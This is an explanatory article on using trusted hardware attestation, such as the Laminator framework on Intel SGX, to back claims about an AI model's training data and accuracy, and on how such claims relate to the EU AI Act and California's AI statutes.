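# Attestation of training properties as evidence of compliance and accountability for AI developers

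## What an attestation is, and the argument from a signature to compliance

Attestation of training properties lets an AI developer back a claim about a model, its training data or its test results with a statement signed by computer hardware. Others can check the claim without seeing the model or the data. The technique comes from computer security, where engineers use it to find out what software a remote machine is running. It has drawn interest in AI governance because laws increasingly require developers to document how they trained and tested their systems.

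Suppose a developer sells a classifier that predicts from a person's census record whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The accompanying document states that the model was trained on 24,000 records, that 8,000 of these came from women, and that the model is 81% accurate on a named test set. (The number of women is invented. The other two figures follow *LAMINATOR* (2024), by Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, who trained such a classifier on records from the 1994 US Census.) A lender wants to buy the model, but the developer will not show it the confidential training records or the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the product. If the developer offered a trial over the internet, the lender could rerun the accuracy test but could not tell from the model's answers how many women were in the data.

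### Model cards and datasheets

The document in this example is a model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed releasing every model with one of these records, which are one or two pages long. A model card covers who built the model and when, its intended use, the data it was tested on, and its test results, broken down by groups such as age and sex. The paper asks for less detail about the training data, since it may be proprietary. In that case, the developer should at least give the distribution of groups in the data, using figures such as "8,000 of 24,000".

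A datasheet does the same job for a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes the name from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a datasheet. The paper contains a long list of questions for the people who made the dataset, such as how many records it has, which subpopulations it identifies and in what proportions, where the data came from, and whether the people in it consented. The income developer's datasheet would include the figures 24,000 and 8,000, along with several paragraphs about data collection.

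Neither group offered its document as proof. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the accuracy of a model card "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise the cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets are "not intended to serve as verification or proof of a dataset's composition". They also opposed automating them, because they wanted dataset creators to stop and think while answering. So attestation can take over only the lines that a program can compute, such as the count of women, and not the statement of what the model is for. A common name for model cards, datasheets and similar records about single outputs is "property cards".

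### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, its hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. If the developer changes one record in the dataset *D* from "male" to "female", the hash *h(D)* changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second dataset with the same hash as the first. The developer therefore commits itself to one particular file by publishing *h(D)*. The lender still learns nothing about the file's contents, because the hash looks equally random whether the file has 8,000 women in it or eight.

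A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer generates a secret key *sk* and a public key *pk*, and computes a signature σ = Sign(*sk*; *m*) on a message *m*. Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(*pk*; *m*, σ), which returns true or false. If the developer signs its model card, the lender can check that the holder of the developer's secret key signed exactly this text and that nobody altered the "8,000" on the way. The developer will also find it hard to deny later that it made the claim. But a valid signature does not show that the count is correct.

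How far the lender can rely on a signature depends on what the lender knows about the key's holder and when that holder signs. Attestation makes use of this by keeping the secret key in hardware built to sign a result only together with a record of the program that produced it.

### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

That hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and whoever administers it. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written software. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, newer ones protect a whole virtual machine and run ordinary programs. Cloud companies already rent these out under the name "confidential computing", which the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI defines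 as the combination of a TEE to run the code and remote attestation to check the TEE from outside.

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes remote attestation roughly as follows. The trusted execution environment (TEE) produces a report containing measurements, which are hashes of the software it has loaded, from the firmware up to the application. It signs the report with an attestation key rooted in the hardware, and the processor's manufacturer vouches for that key. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with known-good values, usually called reference values.

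For the count of women, the developer would go through these steps:

1. It loads a small counting program, the measurer, into a TEE on its own machine, and the TEE hashes the measurer.
2. The measurer reads the dataset, hashes it, and counts the records and the women.
3. The TEE signs the measurer's hash together with the output: Sign(*sk*; *h*(measurer), *h(D)*, 24,000, 8,000).
4. The developer sends the lender this signed statement and keeps the dataset.

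The lender checks that the manufacturer has certified the key, that the signature is valid, and that *h*(measurer) equals the reference value for a counting program whose source code the lender, or someone it relies on, has read. A different measurer can run the model on the test set and have the TEE sign the model's hash, the test set's hash and the 81% result. A third can train the model inside the TEE and bind the dataset's hash to the model's, which gives a proof of training. The lender can link the three statements because *h(D)* appears in the first and third, and the model's hash appears in the second and third. Each statement is roughly what Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, calls a "certificate showing that something came from software with a certain hash".

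*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues in the internet standards community, calls the machine that produces the evidence the "attester", the party that appraises it the "verifier", and the party that acts on the result the "relying party". The lender here is both verifier and relying party, though it could pay a service to do the appraising. The paper also distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, from trust, which is a choice someone makes about it. In the lender's software, the chain of checks ends at a stored key, normally the manufacturer's, that the lender has chosen to trust.

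### From properties of computers to properties of models

The first commercial form of attestation reported hashes of the software a computer had loaded, rather than properties. It used a chip called the Trusted Platform Module, specified by an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group. As a computer starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, so the firmware hashes the boot loader, the boot loader hashes the operating system, and so on. The chip stores these hashes and signs them for a remote party, along with a random challenge from that party so that nobody can pass off an old answer as new.

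This gave the remote party a complete inventory of the machine's software, which would be useful to an attacker, but didn't directly show what the party wanted to know, whether the machine was secure. To work that out from the hashes, it would have needed a list of every acceptable combination of programs and patches. In 2004 Sadeghi and Stüble warned in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that this would lead companies to accept a few mainstream configurations and shut out the rest, including Linux.

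Their remedy was to attest properties instead, for instance that a machine keeps its processes strictly separate. Ideally the hardware would determine which properties a configuration has, but they judged this difficult if not impossible in practice. They therefore proposed that a trusted third party evaluate a configuration *S* and issue a certificate that *S* has property *P*. The machine then proves to the remote party that its chip has signed a configuration and that the third party has certified the same configuration as having *P*. With suitable cryptography, it can do this without revealing the configuration.

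Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004) at IBM's Zurich laboratory arrived at much the same idea that May in *Property Attestation*, which used a "verification proxy" to translate hashes into properties. A few months later, the legal scholar Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, compared Sadeghi and Stüble's scheme with a third proposal, semantic remote attestation, which also aimed to hide the configuration.

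Nearly twenty years later, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) applied attestation to machine learning in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*. They defined "ML property attestation" as technical mechanisms by which a prover, such as a developer, demonstrates relevant properties of a model to a verifier, such as a regulator or a customer. They concentrated on properties like the share of women in the training data, and set four requirements: the verifier should learn nothing else about the data, the check should rarely accept or reject wrongly, it should hold up against a developer who cheats, and it should be efficient. They pointed out that handing over the dataset instead may be illegal or commercially unacceptable, and that a dishonest developer could manipulate what it hands over. Their own mechanism relied on statistical inference and cryptography,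 because they saw hurdles to deploying TEEs. *LAMINATOR*, from an overlapping team, switched to trusted hardware.

In 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble needed a person or an institution to judge whether a configuration deserved the label "secure". By 2023, the attested property could be one that a program computes, such as the number of women in a dataset, so the counting itself needs no third party. But a third party, called a trusted certifier, still has to vouch that the program with a given hash counts women, which is again a certificate of the form "*S* has property *P*". A trusted certifier also has to vouch for whatever no program can compute, such as where the records came from.

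### Other things that go by similar names

A plain model card is a self-declaration, so the lender has only the developer's word for the claim. In a third-party audit, an outside expert gets access to the records and the model and reports on them, and the lender relies on the auditor's competence and independence. An auditor can also follow up on something nobody thought to ask about, such as several hundred records listed as women with identical work histories, whereas a measurer computes only what its code specifies.

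In certification, a recognised body declares that a product meets a standard. Poritz and colleagues gave the example of a version of SuSE Linux evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, offers a small-scale version in which a developer submits a model and Hugging Face computes some metrics on it and signs the result. Duddu and colleagues note in *LAMINATOR* that this covers only the metrics Hugging Face can compute, and that it does not help with a dataset the developer may not disclose even to Hugging Face.

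The word "attestation" causes the most confusion. In law and corporate governance, it usually means that a person signs a statement that something is true, and the statement has force because that person can face consequences if it is false. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses the word in both a technical sense and this one within a few lines, first for technical assurance about a model's performance or fairness, then for paperwork that records approved uses and supports annual reviews. A company officer or a TEE could sign the statement about the 8,000 women without the other being involved.

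### The argument

Suppose now that a rule sets a minimum share of women in the training data of such a classifier, say 30%. The attested share is 8,000 out of 24,000, or one third. The lender runs the verification and gets "true". To go from there to the conclusion that the developer complies with the rule, it needs five premises. A valid signature establishes none of them alone, and each can fail while the signature stays valid:

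1. **The hardware is genuine and its key secret.** *Failure:* the developer extracts the attestation key from a processor it owns and signs "8,000" on a laptop, without counting anything.
2. **The measurer does what its name says.** *Failure:* the program called "count women" also counts every record in which the sex is blank.
3. **The inputs are what they are called and nothing relevant is left out.** *Failure:* the developer relabelled 3,000 men as women before the measurer read the file.
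4. **The attested model is the one in use.** *Failure:* the developer attests one model and answers the lender's queries with another.
5. **The measured property is the one the rule requires.** *Failure:* the rule sets its 30% for each income class separately, and almost all of the 8,000 women are in the lower one.

The premises build on one another. From verification alone, the lender learns that someone who held a certain secret key signed a certain string. With the first premise, the lender can conclude that a real TEE ran a program with a certain hash on a file with a certain hash, and that the output was 24,000 and 8,000. With the second, the lender can conclude that 24,000 is the number of records and 8,000 is the number marked "female". The third adds that the developer trained the attested model on those records, and the fourth adds that this is the model the lender is actually getting.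 The fifth is the only premise that concerns the rule.

Different people can also vouch for different premises. The first is largely a matter for the chip's manufacturer, the second for someone who can read code, and the fifth for a lawyer or a regulator. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge in *LAMINATOR* that their own method doesn't fully establish the second. If a developer attests that it trained a model with a privacy-protecting algorithm, the attestation confirms that the code ran, but not that the code implements the algorithm correctly.

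The developer may have followed the rule even if a premise fails. The data may well have included 8,000 women, but the lender has no better reason to think so than it had from the model card.

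## What the law asks developers to document, and what a computation can settle

The lender's case used a made-up 30% rule because a program can apply it. Few of the laws that now govern AI training contain such a number. Most require the developer to document something, and some also require it to have data or safeguards good enough for a purpose. Whether the measured property is the one the rule requires (premise 5) therefore depends on the wording of each duty.

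### The EU's AI Act after the digital omnibus

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as judging whether a person is creditworthy. It also regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, regardless of how they are used. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "digital omnibus", amended the Act and took effect on 27 July.

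The omnibus postponed most of the duties on developers of high-risk systems, which were to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The EU said it delayed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were both late. A system that reaches the market before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by a separate deadline in 2030. So if the developer sells its income classifier to the lender today, it has no duties yet under the rules on training data, and may never have any if it leaves the design unchanged.

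Those rules are in Article 10. The amended text, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose". The developer must also keep track of where the data came from, examine it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against those biases.

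Article 11 also requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, which include datasheets on the training data, the computing power used, and the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people it will assess. Test reports must be "dated and signed by the responsible persons". This is attestation in the legal sense, so a TEE's signature cannot replace a person's, but a test manager could sign a report that has the TEE's signed figure attached. Since the omnibus, companies up to a certain size may use a simplified form for the Annex IV information.

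Providers of general-purpose models already have duties that took effect on 2 August 2025, although they have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market by that date (European Commission, 2025). A later Commission notice, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement against providers of the most advanced models.

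The European Commission's *Article 53* requires these providers to produce four documents: technical documentation for the authorities, a shorter set of information for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a public summary of the content used for training, which must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow an official template. Providers of open-source models need only the last two, unless the model poses systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, the documentation for the authorities includes the number of parameters, data points, and floating-point operations in training, as well as the energy consumed. It also includes descriptions of where the data came from and how the provider filtered it.

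A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of computer arithmetic, such as a multiplication. If a model's training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, citing a 2024 estimate, puts the cost of a training run that size at tens of millions of euros.

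### State laws and a White House pledge

California has two statutes relevant to training, both in force since 1 January 2026. Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary covers the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted work, and the period in which the developer collected it.

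Senate Bill 53 concerns catastrophic risk. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and requires the largest of them to publish a safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. Officials and evaluators do the verifying, and the report concludes that California still has to build up its capacity for it. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in Illinois and New York, whose RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

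There is no comparable federal statute, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at the White House in September 2026. It provides for independent audits, stronger internal controls, and an independent board-level committee to review internal reports on those controls. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but nobody announced a way of enforcing it. An auditor working under the pledge could ask for attested results, but a company that refused would at most be breaking its pledge.

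### Which duties a program can settle

Most of these duties cover some information that a program can compute and some that it can't. The table separates the two and gives the date from which each duty applies.

| Duty | A program can compute | Someone has to judge | Depends on events outside the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act Article 10, data for high-risk systems (2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Share of each group, missing values, duplicate records | Whether the data is representative enough for the intended purpose, and whether the measures against bias are appropriate | Where the data came from and why someone first collected it |
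| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation (same dates) | Accuracy for each group, computing power used | Whether the accuracy metric suits the system | How people labelled the data |
| Article 53 and Annex XI, documentation of general-purpose models (2 August 2025) | Parameters, data points, operations, test scores | Whether the tests would reveal the model's limitations | Provenance of the data, electricity used |
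| Article 53, public summary and copyright policy (2 August 2025) | Amount of text per source, if the files record the source | Whether the summary is "sufficiently detailed" | Whether authors had reserved their rights |
| Article 51, presumption of systemic risk (2 August 2025) | Operations in a given training run | Which operations count towards the total | Training runs on other machines |
| California AB 2013 (1 January 2026) | Number of data points | How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Purchases, licences, dates of collection |
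| California SB 53 (1 January 2026) and New York RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | Whether a run exceeded 10^26 operations, test scores | Whether the safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate | Whether staff followed the published framework |

Attestation can help directly with the items in the first column. For the other two, it can at most provide a signed number or document that someone uses as evidence. Items can change columns, however. For example, a program can't determine whether a patient consented, but if a hospital issued a signed consent record for every patient, a program could check that each record in the dataset has one. The result would then depend on whether the hospital's consent records are right.

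Even in the first column, a program can compute the wrong thing. The developer in the lender's case attested an overall accuracy of 81%, but Annex IV requires accuracy for specific groups. If women make up a third of the test set, 81% overall could mean 84% for men and 75% for women (two thirds of 84 plus one third of 75 is 81). The signed figure would be true, but the documentation would be incomplete. The developer can easily repair this failure of premise 5 by running a measurer that reports the two groups separately.

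### Counting operations

Of the rules in these laws, the 10^25 threshold is the most similar to the invented 30% rule. The presumption follows from comparing two numbers, without any inquiry into what the model is for.

The number itself takes some work. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the EU's Joint Research Centre published, describes two ways to estimate it. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and by the running time. With 10,000 chips that could each do 10^15 operations a second and manage 40% of that, a run reaches 10^25 after about 29 days. The parameter-based method works from the model instead. For large language models, a common approximation is

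operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over.

Both methods get harder to apply as architectures get more complicated, and the study identifies a need for standardised methodologies. Without a standard method, two honest measurers could put the same model on different sides of the threshold. Article 53(5) of the Act allows the Commission to set methods for measuring and calculating computing power and energy, so that providers' documentation is "comparable and verifiable". If the Commission did so, a measurer could implement the official method, and the lawyer would only need to check, for premise 5, that the measurer had implemented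 it.

An attestation that a run used 1.1 × 10^25 operations is enough to trigger the presumption, but one of 9 × 10^24 does not rule it out, because the threshold applies to cumulative compute and the developer may have continued training elsewhere. To prove that a model is below the threshold, the developer needs evidence about everything it did to the model, which is much harder to supply. Even then, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

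### One third women, under Article 10

If the first four premises hold for the income classifier, the lender knows that 8,000 of the 24,000 records used in training describe women. Article 10 gives no figure to compare this with.

Whether one third is enough depends on the people the lender will assess. The data under-represents women if they make up half of the loan applicants, though 8,000 records may still be plenty for the model to learn from. It over-represents them if the lender serves a trade in which one applicant in ten is a woman. For a classifier that detects prostate cancer, the right share would be close to zero. The phrase "sufficiently representative" in Article 10 could mean that the proportions in the data must roughly match those among the applicants, or that each group must have enough records for reliable predictions. The second standard would be easier for this developer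 to meet.

Article 10(4) also requires the data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate, as far as the intended purpose requires. The developer's records come from the 1994 US Census. For a lender in Lyon in 2028, the incomes in them would be American and more than thirty years old, so it would hardly matter whether women made up 33% or 50% of the records.

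Article 10(3) also lets the developer meet the standard with a combination of datasets. If the developer also trained the classifier on a second file with 12,000 women among 16,000 records, women make up 20,000 of the 40,000 combined records, or half. If the second file has only 1,000 women, the combined share falls to 22.5%. An accurate attestation about the first file alone would understate the combined share in the first case and overstate it in the second.

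It is possible to turn the judgement into a computation by agreeing on a rule first. Let *p* be the share of women in the training data, *q* their share among the lender's applicants, and *t* a tolerance. The rule could be

|*p* − *q*| ≤ *t*.

With *p* at 0.333 and *t* at 0.05, the dataset passes if women are 36% of the applicants (a difference of 0.027) and fails if they are 40% (a difference of 0.067). A measurer can make this comparison inside the TEE and sign the result together with *q* and *t*. Somebody still has to choose *q* and *t*, and decide to compare by sex rather than by age, region or all three at once.

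Duddu and colleagues designed their 2023 scheme around such a number. The developer and the verifier both know the required value in advance, and the scheme tests whether the training data meets it. A draft of Article 10(3) and a US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, motivated the work, and they thought regulation might eventually specify permitted ranges for attributes such as gender. The final Article 10 has no ranges. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could supply some, and a developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. But the standards are late, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. For now, the developer and the lender would have to agree on a number themselves, and it would not bind any authority.

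Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that software will have to judge compliance because AI systems change faster than human experts can review them. They propose an automated "Inspector", possibly a language model, that reads information about a system and identifies breaches of the law. They say this information must be comprehensive and include the system's intended use, since an inspector that lacks a relevant fact may pass a system that breaks the rules. A TEE could run such an inspector and sign its verdict. The lender would then know that a particular language model, given particular documents, had output "compliant". That verdict could be useful in the way a consultant's opinion is, but it would not make the dataset representative, and a supervisor who disagreed could still act.

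### No duty to attest, but some room for it

None of the EU provisions above requires cryptographic attestation or gives it special legal status, and the omnibus did not change that. The two Californian statutes and the RAISE Act also rely on documents that companies write themselves. Duddu and colleagues remarked in 2023 that the draft regulations "do not (yet) spell out technical mechanisms for verifying compliance", and that is still the case. Marino and Lane want the information used in a compliance check to be "attestable", especially where it comes from suppliers the developer can't vouch for, but they describe attestation without access to the underlying data as an open problem.

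A developer can nonetheless use attestation under the existing texts. Annex IV requires a developer that has not followed harmonised standards to describe the solutions it adopted instead, and this description could include attested measurements. Providers of general-purpose models that follow neither an approved code of practice nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, and the Act does not restrict the form of the evidence. In each case, the authority decides how much weight to give the attestation.

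Contracts may be a quicker way to introduce attestation. Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies a model or another component for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If the income classifier were part of a larger credit-scoring product, the company selling that product could insist on attested group counts in this agreement. The supplier could probably refuse, because it's doubtful that attestation counts as generally acknowledged yet. Refusing would become harder to justify if enough customers asked for attestation.

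### Why attest, if authorities can demand the data?

A sceptic could reply that none of this is necessary, because the EU's authorities can inspect high-risk systems directly. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires developers to give market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product rules, full access to the training, validation and testing data that their task requires. An authority can also get the source code if it needs the code to assess conformity and checks based on the data and documentation have not been enough. The authorities must keep what they obtain confidential.

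The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are worded differently. Article 91 lets the Commission request the provider's documentation and "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). If the response is insufficient, or if the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). A 2026 Commission implementing regulation restates that this includes requesting access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. A draft of that regulation also mentioned model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft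 AI Act procedure rules*. Neither article expressly mentions the training data, so the Commission would presumably have to request it as additional information.

An authority with these powers can usually get better evidence from inspection than from attestation, because an official with the income dataset can follow up on oddities as an auditor would. For AI systems the AI Office supervises directly, the omnibus also allows it to enter premises and ask staff for explanations. The Office can use those powers to find out about consent or labelling, which no hash can establish.

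But most of the people who have to rely on a developer's claims are not EU authorities and don't have these powers. The lender has no right under Article 74 to see the census records. A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model receives the information listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which covers the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider curated it, but not the number of data points, which the authorities get. If the company suspects that a provider has broken the rules, it can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened in July 2026, but complaining doesn't entitle it to the data. Even a national body that enforces anti-discrimination law inside the EU has to request documentation under the Act through the market surveillance authority,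 and a regulator in Brazil or California has no claim under the Act.

Sometimes the law bars the developer from sharing the data. Article 4a, which the omnibus added, lets developers use especially sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias where no other data will do. They must not send that data to others or let others access it, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period has ended. The rule would apply to a count by ethnic origin but not to the count of 8,000 women, because a person's sex is not in this category. If the developer runs its bias check in a TEE, the lender can get a signed total without receiving anyone's record, and the total remains available after the data has been deleted and nobody can repeat the count. The developer would be wise to attest a count that it needed for the bias check anyway,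 because Article 4a does not obviously permit extra processing to reassure a customer.

Attestation can also help an authority that has the right to inspect the training data. If a supervisor demands the data in 2028 for a model trained in 2026, it has to work out whether the file the developer hands over is the one used in training. If the developer has a proof of training from 2026, the supervisor can check the file's hash against the one in the proof.

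## How trusted hardware signs a statement about a classifier

The developer can hold such a proof in 2028 only if it trains the model inside trusted hardware in 2026. Laminator, the framework Duddu and colleagues built on Intel's SGX, makes this possible for small classifiers like the one in the lender's case. SGX isolates a single program in an enclave. Laminator has four kinds of enclave: one describes a dataset, one trains a model, one tests it, and one runs it on new inputs. Each produces a few signed lines for a property card.

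### Three attestations for the income classifier

Duddu and colleagues write an attestation in up to four fields. The input consists of the files that go in, the computation is the procedure that turns them into results, and the output is the results plus a signature. The fourth field, the assertion, is what a verifier may conclude from the signature, so the mechanism must sign only if the assertion holds. In symbols, a procedure *f* turns an input *i* into a result *o*, and the enclave releases

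*o*, Sign(*sk*; label, *g*(*i*, *o*)).

The label indicates the kind of attestation, and *g* selects what the signature covers, such as the hash of a confidential file or the value of a count.

For the income classifier, let *D* be the training records and *E* the test records. *A* is a file that describes the layers of the network, *T* is a file of training settings such as the number of passes through the data, and *M* is the trained model. The developer needs three attestations for its model card:

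| | Distribution | Proof of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Dataset | Training | Metric |
| Input | *D* | *D*, *A*, *T* | *M*, *E* |
| Computation | Count all records and those marked "female" | *M* ← Train(*D*, *A*, *T*) | Compare the answers of *M* with those recorded in *E* |
| Output | 24,000 and 8,000 | *M* | 81% |
| Signature | Sign(*sk*; "DistAtt", 24,000, 8,000, *h(D)*) | Sign(*sk*; "PoT", *h(M)*, *h(A)*, *h(D)*, *h(T)*) | Sign(*sk*; "AccAtt", *h(M)*, *h(E)*, 81%) |
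| Assertion | 8,000 of the 24,000 records in *D* have the mark "female" | Training on *D* with *A* and *T* produced *M* | *M* is right on 81% of *E* |

The dataset enclave can also count women within each income class. The lender would need those counts if the 30% rule applied to each class separately, as in the example of a failed fifth premise.

Training usually involves chance, because it starts from random weights and shuffles the records. A second run on the same files would give a slightly different model with a completely different hash. Even if the lender had the data, it could not confirm the proof of training by repeating the run, so it has to rely on the enclave's record that the original run produced *M*.

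The metric enclave computes accuracy as

accuracy = (number of records in *E* where *M*(*x*) = *y*) / (number of records in *E*),

where *x* is a person's record and *y* the income class that the census gives for that person. With 24,000 test records, 81% means 19,440 right answers. The same enclave can compute a fairness measure, such as demographic parity, which is the gap between two groups in how often the model gives a certain answer. If the classifier predicted a low income for 90% of the women and 70% of the men, the gap would be 0.2. For robustness, meaning accuracy on inputs that someone has altered slightly to mislead the model, an enclave first generates the altered test set from *E* and signs its hash. The accuracy measurer then runs on that set.

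### From the measurer to the signed quote

The measurer in each enclave is a Python script that uses PyTorch, a machine-learning library. SGX enclaves can't run ordinary Python programs directly, so Laminator uses Gramine, which supplies the operating-system functions these programs need. When the developer builds an enclave, Gramine hashes the script, PyTorch and the other program files and adds the list of hashes to the enclave. The processor then hashes the enclave's initial memory, including that list. Intel calls the result MRENCLAVE, and it is the *h*(measurer) in the lender's case.

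The measurer hashes the dataset while running, because including the dataset in this hash would mean every dataset needed its own reference value. The developer controls the disk, so if the measurer hashed the file and then opened it again to count the women, the developer could replace the file in between. Laminator prevents this by reading the file into the enclave's protected memory once, hashing it as it is read, and working only from that copy. For a large folder of images, it checks each file against a list of hashes and reports one hash for the whole list.

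The measurer then writes its results as a short text in JSON, a common format for structured data. The text is too long to go into the attestation itself: according to Gramine's *Attestation and Secret Provisioning*, an SGX program can add only 64 bytes of its own choosing. So the measurer puts the hash of the text there. The processor combines this hash with MRENCLAVE in a report, and a separate Intel program, the quoting enclave, signs the report. Intel calls the signed version a quote. Leaving out version numbers and the like, the hardware's signature for the count of women is

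Sign(*sk*; MRENCLAVE, *h*(text)),

and the developer sends the text along with it. The quoting enclave generated *sk* itself. Another Intel enclave on the same machine certifies that key, and Intel issues a certificate for the key of this second enclave.

### What the verifier checks

The lender's software follows the certificates from the quote up to Intel's key and checks the signature. It then hashes the text it received and compares the result with the hash in the quote. If they match, an enclave with this MRENCLAVE produced this text.

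The lender should not believe the text yet, because any enclave can obtain a quote. The developer could write a five-line program that always prints "8,000 women" and get a valid quote for it. Intel warns verifiers that "Trusting the quote is not the same as trusting the enclave". They should at least check whether they recognise the enclave, whether it is in debug mode, and whether its software and the quoting enclave are up to date. Debug mode lets the machine's owner read and change the enclave's memory, so a verifier should never accept a quote from an enclave in that mode. A missing security patch only triggers a warning, and the verifier has to decide whether to accept the quote.

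Laminator's verifier recognises enclaves by looking up their MRENCLAVE in a table, which holds a template for the text each known enclave may assert. The template for the dataset enclave might fix the attribute as "sex" and leave blanks for the dataset's hash and the two counts. A blank matches anything, a fixed word or whole number must match exactly, and the text must have the same field names as the template. The lender's software would therefore reject the five-line program, which isn't in the table. It would also reject an accuracy figure from the dataset enclave, because that enclave's template has no field for one. Decimal fractions must appear as text, since computers may round them differently.

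Duddu and colleagues have in mind an endorser who vouches for each measurer by issuing a certificate for its enclave, though in their prototype they wrote the table into the verifier. A trusted certifier (their example is CIFAR, a Canadian research institute) could similarly sign a statement that the file with hash *h(E)* is a standard test set.

The developer packs its attestations and these certificates into what Duddu and colleagues call an assertion bundle. A bundle can contain statements from several developers and several makes of hardware. Any number of verifiers can check it without asking the developer to run anything again.

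The lender's software assembles a property card from the statements that pass. It merges the JSON fragments about each model, using the model's hash as its name, and converts them to the format that developers use on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a card as a text file with a block of structured data at the top. A test result in that block consists of a task, a dataset, a metric and a value, which the lender's software fills in from text that an enclave has attested.

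Hugging Face has since introduced a simpler format for test results, in which a score can carry a "verified" badge. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the badge means the evaluation ran on the company's own computing service. A reader of a verified score relies on Hugging Face instead of Intel and a measurer.

### How shared hashes join the statements

The lender can combine the three statements because they share hashes. The hash *h(D)* links the count to the proof of training, and *h(M)* links that proof to the accuracy figure. Together, the statements show that the developer trained this model on records, a third of which describe women, and that it classifies 81% of *E* correctly. A certificate for *E* would also show that *E* is a recognised test set.

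If the developer swaps a file, every signature stays valid, but two hashes that should match no longer do. If the developer counts the women in *D* but trains on *D′*, which includes only 1,000 women, the proof of training contains *h(D′)*. The lender then can't connect the model to the count, though it still knows how accurate the model is. If the developer instead trains *M* on *D* but tests a better model, *M′*, the accuracy attestation contains *h(M′)*. The lender then knows which data went into *M* and how well *M′* performs, but not how well *M* performs.

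A swapped test set is harder to detect because none of the other attestations contains *h(E)*, so the lender needs a certificate or a published hash to compare it with. The same is true of the architecture and the training settings, since *h(A)* and *h(T)* appear only in the proof of training. Comparing *h(E)* with *h(D)* would reveal that the developer had tested the model on the training file itself, but not that the developer had copied most of the training records into a new file and tested on that.

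### What the attestations cost

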